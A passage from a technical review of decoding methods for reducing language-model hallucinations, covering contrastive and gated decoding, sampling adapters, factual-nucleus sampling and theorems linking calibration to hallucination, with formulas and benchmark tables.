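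p+(text)^(1+λ) / p−(text)^λ ∝ p−(text) × exp((1 + λ) r/β)

At λ = 1, this is the model that preference training would have produced if the reward were twice as large. This equivalence is exact only for whole texts, so sampling token by token approximates that model.

In tests on two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, the implicit reward rose steadily with the strength of the contrast, λ. A separate reward model also gave the answers high scores when λ was about one or more, and much lower scores when it was smaller. Answer length stayed about the same, so the gain did not come from longer answers.

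But a reward based on what people like may favor a confident false answer over a hesitant correct one. The reward interpretation also hardly applies to most of the methods in the earlier sections. If the amateur is a smaller model or a prediction from a blurred photo, nobody trained the expert to earn a reward relative to it, so the log-ratio is only the difference between two predictions. Chang and colleagues interpret the score as a forecast of a larger model's predictions. This would preserve the score's meaning as a probability, but the forecast often overshoots.

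### Better typical output, fewer possible texts

Some kinds of reshaping improve a model's writing even though they make it worse at predicting real text. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) explains this as a trade of recall for precision. Precision is how closely the model's output resembles real text, and recall is how much of real text the model can produce.

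Pretraining favours recall, because the training loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that occurs. The model therefore gives every token at least a little probability. If the implausible tokens have a combined probability of 0.001 at each step, a 200-token text has an 18% chance of containing at least one of them.

Suppose real text continues a phrase with one of three words, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The model gives them 0.55, 0.28 and 0.09, and gives the remaining 0.08 to a word that never occurs there. A plausibility mask of μ = 0.2 removes every word with a probability below 0.11 (0.2 × 0.55), which includes the invalid word but also the third valid one. If every step were like this, 20 words sampled without the mask would all be valid only 19% of the time. With the mask they would always be valid, but the model could no longer produce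 88% of real 20-word texts.

Meister and colleagues tested temperature and four truncation rules on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. They used the much larger GPT-J as one stand-in for real text. Stronger settings generally raised precision and lowered recall, and intermediate settings produced the text most like human writing. The study relied on automatic measures, and its models are now obsolete.

They did not test contrastive decoding, and their account fits only its mask, which trades recall for precision as they describe. The subtraction moves the output away from whatever the amateur model rates as likely, and it can reduce both precision and recall, as it did when it demoted Canberra. Output that is precise in this sense can also be false. If people often write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that repeats the claim counts as precise.

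Factual-nucleus sampling, from *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), makes the trade stricter as a sentence goes on. A sentence can begin in many ways, but its later words have to fit the claim it has begun to make, so randomness there is more likely to produce an error. The method is nucleus sampling with a threshold that shrinks within each sentence:

threshold at token t = max(ω, p × d^(t−1))

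where p is the starting threshold, d is the rate of decay and ω is a floor. The count restarts with every new sentence. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) used p = 0.9, d = 0.9 and ω = 0.7, which gives thresholds of 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 and then 0.70 for the rest of the sentence.

If the model gives one year a probability of 0.72, other years can still appear among the first three tokens. From the fourth token onwards, the sampler always writes the leading year. This prevents mistakes when that year is correct, but rules out the correct year when it isn't. The 2022 paper reports that greater factuality came with less diversity. The amount of diversity lost isn't fixed, though, since Chang and colleagues got the factuality of a strict nucleus threshold with the diversity of a looser one.

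### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

If reshaping damages calibration, that might not be entirely bad, because Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, a well-calibrated model must make errors.

Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. If a model is trained on n documents, M is the number of these facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by n. A classic result in statistics shows that M is a good estimate of how often the next document will contain a fact that wasn't in the first n. A calibrated model has to give these unseen facts about as much probability as they really have. But it can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of this probability goes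 to falsehoods.

The simplest version of the theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n

where F is the number of true statements of this kind and H the number of plausible false ones. The conditions are quite strict:

- The training documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.
- They contain no errors, and at most one fact each.
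- All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, judging from the training data.
- The model writes without a prompt.

Calibration here also applies to facts rather than tokens. Kalai and Vempala note that old models that predicted each word from only the previous two were calibrated on tokens but mostly wrote gibberish.

The bound is useful only if falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. A birthday has 364 wrong answers for each right one, so the third term would be 300/364, or 0.82, and the theorem would guarantee nothing unless M were higher.

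Kalai and colleagues' 2025 extension removes this weakness and adds prompts and the answer "I don't know". In their model, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random, and the training data either give that answer or abstain. If S is the share of the N training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − C

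where E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. C is a mild measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/E with how often such answers occur in the training distribution. For a billion training examples about birthdays, with S at 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about S, so nobody can prove a much stronger bound.

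Other theorems don't assume calibration and instead concern what a model must give up to avoid all errors. A model could do so by repeating one true sentence, but it would barely function as a language model. Kalai and colleagues summarise the work of Kalavasis and colleagues and of Kleinberg and Mullainathan as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. For such models, the same trade-off between precision and recall is mathematically unavoidable.

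### Miscalibration is not a cure

None of these theorems implies that making a model less calibrated will make it more truthful. Suppose a model knows 80% of the birthdays that people ask about, and the other 20% never appeared in its training data. It could deal with the unknown ones in three ways:

| Response to an unknown birthday | Miscalibration (C) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Draw any date at random | 0 | 19.9% |
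| Always give one favourite date | 20 points | 19.9% |
| "I don't know" | 20 points | 0 |

The last two responses are equally miscalibrated, and in both cases the theorem's lower bound drops to about zero, but only abstaining removes the errors. Greedy decoding always gives one date, and a contrast that only changes which date comes first would do no better. A decoding method can favour abstention, as the previous section described, but then it reduces errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, which shows that hallucination isn't inevitable.

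Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the connection on models they trained themselves. They first used lists of facts about films to train simple models that predict each item from the one before. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned larger models on invented biographies and deliberately made them overconfident by repeating a small share of the examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40% in the small version of Google's T5 model, but increased it in two versions of GPT-2. The GPT-2 models improved, by 8% to 10%, only when the repetition came early. The effect of miscalibration thus depended on how it arose, and Miao and Kearns introduced it through training,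 not decoding.

The theorems also don't cover many of the errors that decoding methods try to fix. Australia's capital appears many times in training data, so a calibrated model need not get it wrong. Kalai and Vempala say the same of book titles and arithmetic, and suggest that invented references have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. They also see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate when it has a source text, because a system that can compare its output with the source can discard the mistakes.

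## Can the damage be limited by intervening at selected words only?

Most tokens in an answer need no correction. After "unic", the next token is almost certainly "orn", so a contrast can only do harm there. A gate is a rule that decides which tokens to correct. If it could pick out the tokens where a model is about to go wrong, the model would keep the benefit of the contrast and lose few correct words. The plausibility mask is already a crude gate, because at μ = 0.1 it blocks any change once the leading token's probability exceeds about 0.91.

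### Subtracting only when the model is uncertain

The usual signal for a gate is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.97, Sydney 0.02 and Melbourne 0.01, the entropy is 0.15. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of about 1.10 (ln 3) for three words.

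An early gate of this kind comes from van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They suspected that an uncertain summariser falls back on words that were common in its training data, whatever the article says. Their method therefore scores each token by

log p(w | article, summary so far) − λ log p(w | summary so far)

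but drops the second term whenever the entropy is below a threshold τ. The second prediction comes from a separate language model that never sees the article. Without the gate, this is the 2016 chatbot formula applied to summaries, and its name is pointwise mutual information.

They tested it on XSum's BBC articles with two models, a small transformer trained on that data and the pretrained model BART. The entropy thresholds were 3.56 and 3.60. A model choosing evenly among about 35 words would have an entropy of 3.56. The table compares beam search with the gated method.

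| Measure | Small transformer | BART |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, overlap with the reference summary | 0.252 → 0.249 | 0.372 → 0.372 |
| FACTScore | 0.155 → 0.167 | 0.126 → 0.128 |
| FactCC | 0.221 → 0.193 | 0.232 → 0.227 |

The gate limited the loss in overall quality. Subtracting at every token cut ROUGE-L by 3.13%, while subtracting only at uncertain tokens cut it by 0.98%. The effect on faithfulness is much less clear, because there were no human judges and the two automatic measures, FACTScore and FactCC, moved in opposite directions. (This FACTScore is unrelated to the similarly named test of biographies.) Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its detector was built for XSum, while FactCC was trained on other news articles.

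One discouraging example from their own paper involves an article about a drunk driver who killed a man on a motorbike. Beam search with the small transformer produced a summary about "the death of a man", but the gated version produced one in which the driver killed "a couple".

Human labels on 500 reference summaries help explain the weak results. The small transformer's entropy averaged 4.20 at the first word of a hallucination and 3.69 at words the article supports, while BART's averaged 3.11 and 2.39. (An appendix swaps the two models' figures, but this version fits the other results better.) The small transformer's threshold of 3.56 is below its average for supported words, so the method probably intervened at a large share of them. BART's threshold of 3.60 is above its average for the first word of a hallucination, so the method probably didn't intervene at many of the words it was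 meant to catch.

The scores fit this. In the small transformer, the method lowered log-probability by an average of 0.35 for supported words and 0.55 for first hallucinated words. In BART, the drops were only 0.07 and 0.13. These differences may overstate how selective the method is, since van der Poel and colleagues chose λ and τ partly to lower the probability of the same hallucinated words.

Later work changed what the method subtracts. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, compare each token's probability with its probability within the article's topic. They reason that when the article is a court report, a model gives higher probability to the usual details of court reports, including ones the article lacks. They report better faithfulness on XSum.

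### Letting entropy set the strength

A threshold treats an entropy of 3.55 and one of 3.57 completely differently. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, avoid this by using the entropy itself as the contrast strength. What they subtract is a prediction made without the model's retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from earlier text. The method works as follows:

1. Before using the model, hide a fact in a long, unrelated text, ask about it, and record how much of the answer each head copies. Rank the heads by this score.
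2. At each token, compute the normal prediction p+.
3. Run the model again with the output of the top-ranked heads set to zero, which gives p−.
4. Set λ to the entropy of p+ and combine the two predictions with the weighted form.

In the three-word examples above, λ would be 0.15 for the confident prediction and 1.08 for the uncertain one. The formula doesn't cap λ, so an entropy of 3.56 would produce a very strong subtraction.

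The reference distribution is better targeted than most because the weakened model mostly loses its ability to retrieve information from the prompt, although it also gets worse at following instructions. Switching off 10 retrieval heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct cut accuracy on NQ-Swap's altered passages from 60.6% to 42.9%, whereas accuracy was 61.4% with 10 random heads switched off instead. On TriviaQA without a passage, switching off the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

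Gema and colleagues compared the entropy rule with greedy decoding and with a fixed λ. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

| Test | 8B, greedy | 8B, fixed λ | 8B, entropy | 70B, greedy | 70B, fixed λ | 70B, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| Natural Questions, with passage | 69.7 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
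| MemoTrap | 65.9 | 69.5 | 74.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 74.1 |
| IFEval | 70.2 | 69.1 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 56.6 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 |

The method clearly helps when the answer or instruction is in the prompt, but it does almost nothing for facts the model has to recall. The baseline is greedy decoding, so the gain can't be due to the mask or a weak sampler. A fixed λ already gives most of the benefit on the two question sets with passages. On IFEval, the 8B model lost more with the entropy rule than with a fixed λ, so adapting λ did not reliably reduce the harm.

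On TruthfulQA, the share of written answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 44.6% to 53.0% for the 8B model and fell from 66.5% to 49.1% for the 70B model. These figures exaggerate the changes, because both models often replied "I have no comment" and the automatic judge sometimes counted that reply as informative. An appendix gives separate scores for the questions that the models did answer. Combining those scores with the refusal rates gives a rise from about 34% to 38% of all questions for the 8B model and a fall from about 35% to 31% for the 70B model.

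### A trained switch

A gate can also learn from examples of errors. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* trains a small network to switch DoLa, the contrast between early and final layers, on and off:

1. GPT-4o reads a model's answers next to the correct ones and marks the false parts. A program then labels each token as hallucinated or not.
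2. The network learns to predict these labels from the numbers and logits in several of the model's layers.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network. It earns 1 point for switching DoLa on at a hallucinated token and 2 for leaving a sound token alone. It loses 1 point for an unnecessary correction and 5 for a missed one.
4. During generation, the network chooses between DoLa's scores and the ordinary prediction at every token.

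The heavy penalty for missed errors makes the network intervene readily. It caught 91% of the tokens labelled as hallucinated, compared with 61% under the default rewards. Its precision was 71%, so 29% of its interventions were on tokens that didn't need one. A more basic limitation is that the labels mark where the model went wrong without indicating whether DoLa would correct the error.

The table shows averages over five open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. LongFact tests long answers by checking each claim in them.

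| Test | Greedy | DoLa at every token | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 71.1 | 70.3 | 75.1 |
| GSM8K | 64.4 | 62.3 | 68.1 |
| LongFact, share of correct claims | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

The best evidence that choosing the tokens matters is that, on GSM8K, DoLa at every token did worse than greedy decoding for four of the five models, while the switch did better for all five. A test of recommended software packages shows the same pattern. With CodeGemma, 12.9% of the JavaScript recommendations were hallucinated under greedy decoding, 22.4% with DoLa and 11.3% with the switch. Across nine models and two programming languages, the switch beat greedy decoding in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was GLM-4 on JavaScript, where the hallucination rate rose from 9.6% to 13.1%.

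It is harder to say how well the switch would work on unfamiliar questions. The labelling prompts cover TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and GSM8K, so the network seems to have learned from the same kinds of questions that the paper tests.

The paper also tested a simple confidence threshold in place of the network, and it usually did worse than greedy decoding on StrategyQA. But that version applied DoLa when the model was confident, whereas van der Poel and colleagues intervened when it was uncertain, so the result is little evidence about their kind of threshold.

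### Correcting the least confident tokens

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so even a rare bad correction could derail them. Tang and colleagues intervene only where confidence is low compared with the tokens just before. They define confidence as

C = −(1/k) Σ ln p_j

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens. It may look odd that a higher value means more confidence. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the others in the top k get almost none, and their logarithms make the average large. With k = 3, the confident prediction from the start of this section has C = 2.85 and the uncertain one has C = 1.12.

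The method has three steps:

1. Keep a window of recent confidence values, and use it to set one threshold for unusually low confidence and another for unusually high confidence.
2. Maintain a second version of the text in which a meaningless placeholder replaces each high-confidence token of the reasoning.
3. When the current token's confidence falls below the low threshold, subtract the prediction made from the second version, using the weighted form. Otherwise, leave the normal prediction alone.

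Confident tokens tend to hold the facts and intermediate results that later steps depend on. Removing them makes the reference distribution more uncertain. Tang and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the effect with that of replacing less confident tokens.

Llama 2's chat version had an average entropy of just 0.27 on maths problems in Shi and colleagues' tests, so an absolute threshold of 3.6 would hardly ever trigger a correction. A relative threshold avoids this problem, but one that marks the lowest tenth of recent values will correct roughly a tenth of the tokens even in a passage where the model makes no mistakes.

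The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on four maths competitions, with eight attempts per problem.

| Competition | Sampling at temperature 0.6 | With gated contrast |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 68.0 | 70.8 |
| HMMT 2025 | 45.6 | 48.3 |

All 12 comparisons favoured the gated method, and its answers to the AIME problems were shorter. The AIME 2025 gain is probably overstated, because each model's score there is the best from four threshold settings tried on those same problems. With the least favourable setting, the 8B model didn't improve. The tests on the other three competitions reused the settings chosen on AIME 2025, so their gains of about 3 to 4 points are more reliable.

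The cause of the gain is less certain. Tang and colleagues compared their method with sampling, but not with greedy decoding or with the same contrast applied at every token. Subtracting a flat prediction also sharpens the original one, much as lowering the temperature does. A useful control would be to lower the temperature at the same low-confidence tokens, which would need no second prediction.

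### Confident errors and uncertain truths

Gates based on entropy or confidence rely on the model being uncertain when it is about to make a mistake. This is true on average. When Gema and colleagues applied DeCoRe to MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, entropy per token averaged 0.32 for correct answers and 0.44 for incorrect ones. When the model was given the relevant passages, the averages were closer, at 0.28 and 0.33. Because the gap is so small, any threshold will miss many errors and flag many correct answers.

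Two invented answers to the question about Australia's capital show both failures. In each, the gate opens at an entropy of 1 and the contrast strength is λ = 1.

In the first, the model is confidently wrong, with Sydney at 0.95, Canberra at 0.04 and Melbourne at 0.01. The entropy is only 0.22, so the gate stays shut and the model writes "Sydney". A better reference distribution wouldn't help, because the method doesn't use it while the gate is shut. DeCoRe's sliding strength barely helps either. At λ = 0.22, Canberra could overtake Sydney only if the weakened model rated Sydney more than 30 million times as likely as Canberra.

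In the second, the model knows the answer but could begin it in several ways:

| First token | Model | Reference | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| The (capital is Canberra) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| It (is Canberra) | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The first three tokens all lead to a correct answer, but the entropy is 1.24, so the gate opens. The reference model also predicts the correct capital, and subtracting its prediction puts Sydney first. A plausibility mask of μ = 0.1 wouldn't prevent this, since Sydney's probability is above the cutoff of 0.045. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which may be unrelated to uncertainty about the fact.

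Confident errors are probably the bigger problem for overconfident chat models, and they become more common once a mistake has begun. In the XSum summaries, BART's average entropy was 3.11 at the first word of a hallucination but 2.45 at the words after it, almost as low as the 2.39 at supported words. An entropy-based gate that misses the first word is therefore much less likely to catch the rest of the false statement.

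Huang points out that after a model has named the wrong person, adjusting the next tokens may only produce a fluent sentence about that person. A method that goes back to an earlier token or searches for new evidence could replace the name. Huang adds that a fair comparison with a method that can go back should give every method the same budget of tokens or time.

The learned switch could catch confident errors, because its training labels are based on mistakes rather than uncertainty. The paper doesn't break down its results by confidence, so this remains untested. None of the four papers' main results show what share of tokens the correction changed or how many correct answers became wrong. Those two figures would be the most direct test of whether a gate limits the damage.

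### The cost of a second prediction

Correcting fewer tokens doesn't necessarily save much computing. Entropy can be calculated from the normal prediction, so a method with an entropy threshold can skip the reference prediction for tokens it won't correct. DeCoRe has to run the model a second time for every token because λ, the weight of its correction, is never exactly zero.

A version of DeCoRe that needs less computation pairs the 70B model with a masked 8B model. It scored 75.9% on NQ-Swap, about the same as greedy decoding, but its IFEval score fell from 77.5% to 61.4%, so the usual problem with a small amateur returned.

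The learned switch needs no second run, but it reads several layers at every token to decide whether to intervene. It was 3% to 5% slower than applying DoLa at every token, and 7% to 62% slower than greedy decoding, depending on the model. It also requires a one-time effort to label errors and train the network.

Tang and colleagues describe their overhead as minimal, but their method keeps a second cache (stored internal numbers for earlier text) as large as the first. They also write that the contrast needs no extra model evaluations, which doesn't match their pseudocode, because each token has to pass through the model again before the second cache can hold it. A program could process these tokens in batches, though.

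| Method | Source of the subtracted prediction | Preparation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated mutual information | Separate language model | Train that model, choose λ and τ | All token scores |
| DeCoRe | Same model without its retrieval heads | Find the heads | Attention heads and token scores |
| Learned switch | Early layers of the same model | Label errors, train the network | Internal layers and token scores |
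| Gated contrast for reasoning | Same model with placeholders | Choose thresholds | Token scores and control of the context |

All four methods need token scores, so none can run on a service that returns only text. DeCoRe and the learned switch also need access to the model's internal layers or attention heads, which usually means having the weights.

Tang and colleagues' confidence score uses only the top k tokens, so a service that returns log-probabilities for just a few leading tokens would be enough to compute it. Those log-probabilities would not give the exact entropy, and a token missing from the reference's short list would have no reference score to subtract. The user would also have to choose each token outside the service and send the text back to get the next one, with another request whenever the gate triggered an intervention. A long answer would take thousands of requests.
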